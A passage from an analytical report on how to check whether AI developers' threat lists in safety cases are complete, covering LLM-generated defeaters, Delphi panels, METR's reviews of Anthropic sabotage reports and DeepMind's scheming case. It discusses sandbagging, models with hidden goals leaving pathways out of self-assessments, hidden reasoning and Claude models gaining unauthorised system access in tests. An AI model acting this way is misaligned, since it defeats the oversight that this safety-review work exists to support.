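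*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses 171 defeaters that a 2024 project generated with a language model. The defeaters concerned two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One defeater, for example, was that the collider's safety argument relied entirely on a single system for detecting stray beams. Two safety experts scored each defeater's description of what the flaw was, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered. They gave each of these three parts a 0 if it was missing or unusable, a 1 if it was generic and a 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

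The experts rarely scored a reason 0, but they judged between a quarter and a third of the reasons to be generic, and they often disagreed about which ones. In the cruise control case, their scores for the reasons matched 56% of the time, which is no better than chance. Across both cases, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. An organiser should therefore keep any candidate that either of two reviewers considers material. The scores do not cover defeaters that the model failed to produce.

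Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues come closest to measuring recovery in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). They built a tool that uses a language model to carry out a systems-theoretic process analysis, a method that looks for unsafe instructions passing between the parts of a system. They had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles its analysis recovered. A pair of strong models recovered 26 (90%) and a weaker pair recovered 15 (52%), so recovery depended heavily on the choice of model.

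Recovering a forgotten threat would be harder. The models worked under instructions that already contained the principles, and a principle counted as recovered if certain words appeared in the text. (Instructions were not the whole explanation, since the models raised the most hazards specific to AI tools when they had no such instructions.)

The tool's use of blank entries is still worth copying. For every action by every part of the system, the tool creates four blank entries, one for each way an action can be unsafe, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Tetteh and colleagues call this completeness by construction. But the model also writes the list of parts and actions, without any such constraint, and a part it omits gets no entries. People who know the system should check that list before the model continues.

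Models may also miss hazards that are not apparent from the description they receive. *RECALL-MM* (2025) compared the hazards that a model predicted for consumer products with actual recalls. On the study's measure of predictive performance, the model scored 0.93 for choking but only 0.32 for poisoning, a hazard that usually cannot be seen. A similar hazard for an AI system might be a forgotten password that gives it access to another company's servers.

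Judging which hazards are serious seems to be harder for models than describing them. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models cases from 3,000 industrial hazard analyses of cars. Every case involved the same malfunction, a car accelerating or applying force when it shouldn't, so the study tested how well models could describe its consequences in different traffic situations, not whether they could think of new malfunctions. The models were very good at naming who was at risk, but they often left out an important part of the situation, and the best score for linking events correctly to it was only 0.2 out of 1.

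The models also dismissed real hazards. When Wu and colleagues gave them a few worked examples, the models wrongly rated 15% of the hazards that needed special safety measures as needing none. When the models also had to write out their reasoning, the figure rose to 41%. In a brainstorming session, then, models should suggest candidates and people should decide which are material. Participants should finish their own lists before seeing the models' suggestions, because a long, fluent list from a model could limit their thinking just as the developer's list would.

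### Shared training data and self-assessment

Using several models can make up for one model's gaps, but only if their gaps differ. If five models each have an independent 30% chance of naming a missing threat, the chance that at least one names it is 83%. If they all have the same gaps, the chance stays at 30%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text.

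Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, found an extreme case of a shared gap. Five models from different developers assessed sensor readings from physical equipment. They almost always detected when one sensor had exceeded its safety limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high but each just below its limit. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were old, and newer ones may do better. The gap still matters because missing combinations are also the hardest omissions to find with other checks.

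Another problem is that a model trained on public text may repeat the contents of the MIT repository and Anthropic's risk reports without working anything out. Its list would then look impressive but add little to a crosswalk. Giving each model different material, such as incident reports or a description of the system's permissions, is more likely to reveal new threats than asking more models the same question.

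A list of threats written by the model under review could be incomplete, even though the model may know more about its own abilities than anyone else. Anthropic's pathways include "Diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D", and listing a model's threats is safety-relevant R&D. A model with hidden goals could leave out the pathway it intended to use, and reviewers would have no reason to suspect a list of 30 other plausible ones. A well-meaning model can also miss a threat if the weakness that makes it dangerous stops it from recognising the danger. For instance, a model that cannot tell which files are confidential is unlikely to warn that it might leak them.

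Tetteh and colleagues' tool analysed itself quite well, but they tested its ability, not its honesty. Reviewers can still use a model's suggestions about itself, because people can check each one, but they should give no weight to a threat's absence from the model's list.

### Sessions that add nothing to the list

If a session produces no new material threat, the organiser can judge its thoroughness by counting how many entries on the hidden list the participants came up with. Suppose the chance of an omission was 50% before the session. If the participants reproduced six of eight pathways, the estimated detection rate is roughly 0.75, and the chance of an omission falls to 20%. If they reproduced only two, it falls only to 43%. Both the 20% and 43% figures are probably too low, for the same reasons as in a seeded-omission test.

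The stopping rule also calls for caution, because after three participants in a row have added nothing, the chance that the next one will add something could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. After ten in a row, the upper limit is 26%. These figures apply only to further participants of the same kind, so a fraud investigator might still add something after ten machine learning engineers have added nothing. Running one language model ten times does not count as ten participants.

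## Delphi panels

In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously over several rounds, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Unlike in a brainstorming session, the experts don't have to meet, and junior members may be less hesitant to contradict senior ones. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the estimates were within about a factor of two of one another, though nobody could check whether they were right.

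### The procedure, round by round

To check a threat list, an organiser could run a panel like this:

1. The organiser sends each expert a description of the system and a definition of serious harm. Working alone, the experts name every threat they can think of and explain how each would cause harm.
2. The organiser merges duplicates and sends everyone the combined list, without names. The experts rate how likely and how severe each threat is, give reasons, and add any threats that the list brings to mind.
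3. The organiser returns the spread of ratings and the anonymous reasons. Experts can revise their answers or defend them.
4. The organiser repeats the third step until a stopping rule applies.

The organizers should choose a stopping rule before the panel starts. The panel could stop after a fixed number of rounds, or once answers stop changing and nobody adds a threat. Agreement alone is a poor stopping rule for a completeness check, because a panel can quickly agree on a list with a serious gap.

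The experts are anonymous to one another, but the organiser knows who wrote what and can ask an expert to explain a threat that nobody else mentioned.

### Naming threats and scoring them

People often use "Delphi" for two different exercises. In an open first round, experts name threats themselves, so they can identify ones the safety case omits. In a rating round, they score a list somebody else wrote and can report omissions only if the questionnaire invites additions.

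A large panel helps greatly in an open round, where members can suggest threats that aren't on the list. Suppose one specialist in 50 knows of a threat that everyone else has missed. A panel of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of 272 has a 99.6% chance. The organiser learns of the threat only if that person mentions it, which can't happen if the panel only scores a fixed list.

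A blank line for additions at the end of a rating form is better than nothing, but probably much less effective than an open round. In the 1978 fault-tree experiments, people had a line for "all other problems" but gave it far too little weight.

### The MIT study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. The study and the repository are not independent sources, because Slattery, who led the repository, and Saeri, who also worked on it, are both on the study's core team.

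The team recruited experts by emailing people in its own database, taking nominations from participants, offering a public self-nomination form, and approaching people through professional networks. It invited 826 people through the first two routes, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. To qualify, experts needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

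The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The survey filled in each person's previous answers, which saved effort but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to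 reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, on average. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
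| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

With pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

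### Missing risks in the MIT study

Saeri and colleagues do not report asking experts to propose missing risks, and the list had the same 24 entries at the start and end of the study. The team chose the taxonomy partly because it wanted confidence that the list covered the full range of AI risks. The study therefore assumed that the list was complete, and its ratings are not evidence for that assumption.

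Experts could write comments, though, and some used them to question the survey's categories. One asked for a new type of actor for people subject to an AI system's decisions, such as someone refused a loan, although the survey's "affected stakeholder" seems to cover them. Others struggled to rate AI welfare because none of the severity scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts and warn readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

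The comments also include pathways more specific than any of the 24 headings. One expert imagined an AI system that controls laboratory experiments and creates a dangerous virus while trying to solve a problem for people, and the virus escapes. Another mentioned many AI agents behaving alike and setting off a financial meltdown. The virus example resembles the innocent mistakes that Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways leave out, so a reviewer could have found it useful even though nobody had asked the expert to name missing threats.

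The published comments are a poor source of rare ideas. The team selected three to five excerpts for each risk, partly for reflecting a pattern across several experts. This criterion helps show readers what the panel thought, but it makes a threat that only one expert raised less likely to be included. A reviewer using such a study to find omissions should read all the comments.

The make-up of the panel also matters. Of those who gave an employer, only nine worked for a frontier AI company. The others probably knew little about which internal tools a model can use, and several of Anthropic's pathways depend on that. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America and two people were from Africa.

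### Disputes about the probabilities

If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against any such calculation because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, a weapon designed with AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm".

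The financial threshold also makes the figures higher than the word "catastrophe" suggests. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a future that was good overall. Others treated the threshold as $20 billion a year for five years and wrote that fraud using AI had already passed it. The scale also had a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct option. The team acknowledges the gap. It had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already caused more damage than that every year.

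When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on an online forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they barely changed, people may be associating AI with dangers that exist anyway. One of the experts had similarly asked during the study whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. Comparing the study's two scenarios doesn't show how much risk AI adds, because both include AI and differ only in the efforts to control it.

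The team responds that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. Slattery told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that the researchers are "not saying these things are definitely going to happen". The team also concedes that its experts are not proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled generalist forecasters do. Another team member, Neil Thompson, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable. His comparison assumes that the 10% is a reasonable estimate of the risk itself, which fits badly with the team's concessions.

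Saeri and colleagues defend the overall results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that would still allow a true figure of 1% where the panel gave 10%. Some published estimates are much lower, but they are for a more extreme event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an expert estimate of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, defined as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Both results can be right, since a loss of $100 billion is far more likely than 800 million deaths.

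### A panel of language models

In February 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* described a Delphi panel that used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of people. The researchers wanted to estimate how likely each defeater in the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues was to hold up. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as economist and futurist, with some roles appearing twice, and set the model to vary its answers widely.

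Each copy read a description of an event and gave a probability between 0% and 100%. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, every copy received the group's statistics and the individual answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds. A copy that repeated a wrong answer would therefore count for more than one that corrected itself.

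To validate the method, the researchers tested it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions all dated from after the model's training data ended, and their answers were already known. The panel was better calibrated than the final human forecasts, meaning its probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. The researchers found this encouraging because the human forecasters could have had over six months' more information.

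However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events in a set happen, for example, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. Its members also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

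The researchers then ran the process ten times for each of eight defeaters.

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it holds | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have data that evaluators lack | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
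| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance a model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

The small deviations show that the process is repeatable but not that it is right, because 50 copies of one model may share the same mistakes. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%, so they do little to help a developer decide which of those seven problems to tackle first. The low figure for scheming deserves particular caution because it is a language model's estimate of whether language models will deceive people.

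Newer models may well do better. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 a model equalled the accuracy of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on the institute's benchmark. The institute's dashboard now takes the median forecast of four leading models for a range of catastrophes. In September 2026 the median probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.47%, close to the human experts' 0.3%. Better forecasting would improve the ratings but would not add missing threats to the list. The GPT-4o-mini panel rated eight defeaters that Goemans and colleagues had already written down and was not asked to suggest more.

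The researchers suggest combining models with human experts, who would see the models' estimates and reasons and correct them with more recent information.

### Accuracy and conformity

Experts on a Delphi panel usually converge. They may be learning from each other's reasons, or they may just be moving towards the majority. The group's answer improves if the best-informed experts keep their answers and the others move towards them, but when everyone moves towards the middle, the answers get closer together without becoming more accurate.

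Two reviews of the research reached different conclusions. In 1991 Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. He concluded that panel members came to agree mainly because seeing a summary of the group's answers put pressure on them to conform. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than simply averaging separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and many of the experiments had used students answering general-knowledge questions instead of experts in their own field.

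Rowe and Wright's count is good evidence that a second round often helps, but it does not rule out conformity, because the average can improve even if some people follow the crowd. Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant published an experiment that shows how strong the pressure to conform can be. They included a bogus item in a Delphi study about education, and participants at first rated it low. When the researchers falsely reported that the group had rated it highly, participants raised their ratings to well above average.

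In the MIT comments, one expert raised a rating for schools from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable after considering other people's points about student data and uneven technical resources. Another kept an unpopular rating, arguing that holding regulators responsible for AI risks was like holding judges responsible for crimes. The published results do not compare the first round with the last, so readers cannot tell how much the panel's ratings changed overall, or why.

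The experts still disagreed on some questions. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the team counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and enough experts chose the median itself. Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard 81% of the time, but ratings of "moderately vulnerable" met it only 14% of the time. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the chance of a catastrophe, the figure that attracted most of the attention.

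### Using a panel to check a threat list

Conformity cannot affect an open first round, because nobody has seen anyone else's answers. It becomes a danger once voting starts, so the organiser should ask for reasons when a threat gets a low rating and, as in a brainstorming session, should not use votes to discard threats. Asking for missing threats in the first round also means that panellists can name them before anyone drops out. With losses like those in the MIT study, a panel's only specialist in a subject would have about a one-in-five chance of leaving before the end.

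The accuracy research scores numerical answers, so it gives no detection rate for missing threats. An organiser can estimate that rate by hiding the developer's list in the first round, as in a brainstorming session. A panel that only scores a fixed list has a detection rate of zero, so if the chance of a material omission was 50% before the panel met, it is still 50% afterwards, even if all 272 experts agree on every score.

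Ratings are more useful after a crosswalk has found a gap. Anthropic's February 2026 report has no threat model for people using AI in cyberattacks, and the MIT panel gave the subdomain that includes such attacks a 21% chance of catastrophe. A developer would need a good reason to dismiss that gap as minor. Competitive dynamics, which the earlier crosswalk marked as a possible omission, also scored highly. But Burnham quotes Slattery calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so a reviewer should ask which listed pathways a race between developers would make worse, as well as whether competitive dynamics needs its own entry.

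Even then, the score covers a whole category. The 21% combines lone hackers with national weapons programmes, and it concerns every AI system in the world over five years. A safety case is usually about one system, so reviewers still have to work out how much that system would add to the risk.

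## Reviewers working with the developer's confidential evidence

Most of the experts on the MIT panel had no inside knowledge of a developer's systems, but a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can ask for confidential information. METR, the non-profit evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, has done this several times. In three of its reviews, published between October 2025 and May 2026, it also judged whether Anthropic had considered enough ways things could go wrong.

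### What METR received and what it asked for

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a capability threshold. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, such as that the model had no surprising abilities METR hadn't heard about. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

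METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower. Another of the five subjects was how much pressure training put on the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out. Anthropic had answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

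METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* came out in May and covers one part of the company-wide report from February.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated R&D section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of official review | August 20 to October 26, 2025 | February 11 to March 4, 2026 | March 6 to April 27, 2026 |
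| Main confidential material | Unredacted report, internal review, test data | Unredacted report, draft internal review | Internal review, some monitoring results, staff survey questions |
| Follow-up | Checklist, five requests, one interview | More than two dozen questions | Discussion of a list of disagreements |
| Issues left after revisions | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
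| View of Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but because of outside evidence |

### The grade for the completeness claim

METR split each report into claims and judged whether each claim had adequate information and rigorous reasoning, and whether METR agreed with it. "Sufficient" means METR had no issues or only minor ones. A "significant" issue casts real doubt on a claim without changing the report's main conclusion, and a "critical" issue would make METR reject that conclusion.

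The claims METR graded in both sabotage reviews include the completeness claim, which says that low risk across the listed pathways means low sabotage risk overall. Both times, METR agreed with the claim and marked the reasoning and the information "sufficient".

METR does not say in either review how it tested this claim, and none of the issues it describes is about it. The five requests for detail concerned other subjects, and the checklist covered the model's abilities, reasoning and test results, but not threats outside the developer's list. By contrast, METR explains that it considered testing the monitors with its own data and why it decided against it. METR may well have looked for other pathways and found nothing worth reporting, but readers can't tell, because it grades a claim "sufficient" whenever it has no serious objection.

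An earlier version of the first review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The difference doesn't show how many problems Anthropic fixed in the report, because Anthropic answered some points privately and METR added new issues along the way. None of the 12 published issues is a missing pathway, but the counts don't show whether any of the removed issues was one. Nine of the 12 are about Anthropic's three general claims on the model's reliability, its ability to hide its reasoning, and its goals.

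The published review identifies a gap within two listed pathways, which is the closest it comes to finding an omission. METR thought Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might interfere with carrying out safety research and paid too little attention to how it might steer the research. METR graded this a minor issue.

### Two items missing from the second report

Besides the leaks pathway, Anthropic dropped a claim between the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report that the pilot had listed as "load-bearing", meaning that it has to remain true if the conclusion is to apply to later models. The claim was that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Such use might give the model more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. METR pointed out that the pilot had included this claim and called its absence a significant issue. If the claim isn't listed, the argument that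 the risk from sabotage at other AI developers is low could stop holding without anyone noticing.

METR doesn't mention the missing pathway. It lists the eight without comparing them with the earlier nine, which would have taken a few minutes, and leaks don't come up in the issues it kept or in those it withdrew after Anthropic revised the report. METR may have thought that leaks added little to the total risk. Even so, this is about as close as any published review comes to a seeded-omission test, because two items disappeared from a document whose previous edition METR had studied for two months, and METR objected in writing to the loss of one.

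METR did find a missing threat in the first draft of the same report. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to models running inside the company, and METR objected that this "assumed away" the possibility of harmful behaviour spreading among copies of the model outside and then reaching those inside. METR graded the issue minor. It sent Anthropic its draft review on February 25 and withdrew the objection after Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. Few checks of a threat list have led to a documented change within a week.

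### Acceleration without full automation

The clearest omission METR found is in the third review. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development in key fields and was not close to doing so. Anthropic considered this enough to show that the risk from automated R&D was low for the time being.

METR agreed with the first step but was "uncertain" about the second. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the research direction, that would fall short of full automation. It could still speed up AI progress enormously and lead to the harms Anthropic was worried about. METR graded the gap a significant issue.

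A crosswalk would not have found this gap, because automated R&D was already on Anthropic's list and would have matched any outside entry for dangerous capabilities. Everything just short of the threshold was missing. Such a gap is probably easier to spot than a missing pathway, since a reader who knows the end point can ask what happens before it. METR also knows this subject unusually well, having run randomised trials of how much AI helps software developers.

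It is harder to say whether the omission was material. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, so adding the threat would not have overturned the conclusion. But METR relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of a field being automated. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

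Anthropic first responded to a different objection, about its main evidence, a survey of 16 employees. It had counted one employee who never directly answered the crucial question as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the issue from its updated review. The updated review kept the objection about partial automation and still graded it significant. Anthropic had left this threat out of its argument. It almost certainly knew of the possibility, because it was already monitoring its own research for signs of acceleration and had shared some of the results with METR.

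By August 2026, Anthropic had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research, and its new company-wide report addressed acceleration directly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. METR's objection may have contributed to these changes, but by then acceleration was hard to ignore anyway.

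In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how much the models' improvement had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An omission that did not affect the conclusion about one model in May could therefore have considerably affected a similar argument about its successors.

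### Access, time and redaction

Confidential access mostly helped METR to test claims that Anthropic had already made. It revealed the training pressure and the miscounted survey answer, for example. The gap about partial automation was visible in the public report, and anyone who read the argument carefully enough could have raised it. (The monitoring results that METR saw in confidence may have drawn its attention to the subject.)

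Preparing for a review sometimes exposes a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the scan had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

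METR's March review of Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. The January incident doesn't contradict that record, because it happened during a test, but it does show that a finding of "no known incidents" depends on how thoroughly the developer has looked.

Reviewers have had very different amounts of time. METR had three weeks for the second review. According to Bot Mutiny, the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around 15 interviews, compared with one for the pilot. Between these two, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report and described itself as "relatively lightweight". In that section, Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient,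 so the most explicit version of the completeness claim received one of the quicker reviews.

Reviews also become outdated quickly. By the time METR finished reviewing the February report, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

The redactions in the first two sabotage reports were small, and METR thought them reasonable. But METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what readers can miss. Anthropic publicly put its speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure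 was plausible.

Redaction makes public reviews of threat lists particularly hard to interpret. A reviewer who discovers an unlisted way for a model to cause a catastrophe may have good reason not to publish it, so a review that mentions no missing threats is weaker evidence of a complete list than it seems. Readers can at least check the redaction statement in METR's reviews, since METR has had the right to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything.

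Anthropic could also veto the second and third reviews altogether. METR hopes to end this veto power, which it attributes to the process still being a pilot. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it never appeared. OpenAI's conditions were no looser when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

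### Choosing the reviewer and the starting point

A developer's choice of reviewer affects which omissions are likely to be noticed. METR says it lacks expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It did not review the two sections of the February report on chemical and biological weapons. None of the three reviews covered the choice of threat models for the company-wide report, so a missing category, such as people using Claude for cyberattacks, fell outside all of them. Hiring a good specialist for every listed threat would not solve this, because nobody would be responsible for finding missing threats.

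Critics also doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and in May it was willing to call the company's evidence inadequate, which counts against the idea that it simply approves what it receives. But the ties matter for a completeness check even if everyone is honest, because people who share an office and read the same papers are likely to think of the same threats.

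The order of work makes this worse. In each sabotage review, METR summarised Anthropic's pathways and then graded them one by one in a table that kept Anthropic's numbering. The fault-tree experiments suggest that working from a supplied list in this way makes gaps harder to notice. For the R&D section, METR had no such list and picked out the main claims itself, which may have made it easier to question how they fitted together, though three reviews are too few to tell.

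### Embedded evaluators

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and office space and can use internal tools, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

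OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, by which time its use inside the company may already have created some of the most serious risks. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face break-in as an incident that testing the finished model could not have caught. An evaluator inside the company could also see what access the model actually has.

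Neither company has clearly made searching for unlisted threats part of the reviewers' job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes evaluators who share evidence and conclusions about the risks of building its models, which would allow such a search without requiring one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific in a September passage that Gyges quotes, saying that embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Reported incidents could expose a missing threat, but only after something has gone wrong.

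At OpenAI, each group works within an agreed scope, so the answer depends on that scope. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to "protect against blind spots", but defined them as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. An assessor who starts from the developer's claims has the same problem as one who starts from its threat list.

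In March, METR had already recommended a more promising task, a broad analysis of how people at Anthropic use AI systems and what opportunities for sabotage this gives the models. An embedded team is well placed to do that and could begin with the models' actual permissions and uses before looking at the eight pathways. Any opportunity that none of the eight covers would then be a candidate for the list.

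## Reviewers who draw up their own pathways before judging the developer's

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case drew up their own pathways, whereas METR started its sabotage reviews from Anthropic's list. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the work for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Unlike METR, they had no confidential evidence. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

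### What DeepMind claimed

The safety case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models in 2025. DeepMind did not try to show that the model had good goals, only that it could not do severe harm by scheming if it had bad ones. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use details of its own deployment) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
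2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The first step depends on three threat models, in which an AI sabotages code, research or people's decisions. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The second step depends on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

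The first step relies on an unstated claim of completeness. If some route to severe harm needs less stealth or awareness than DeepMind assumed, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

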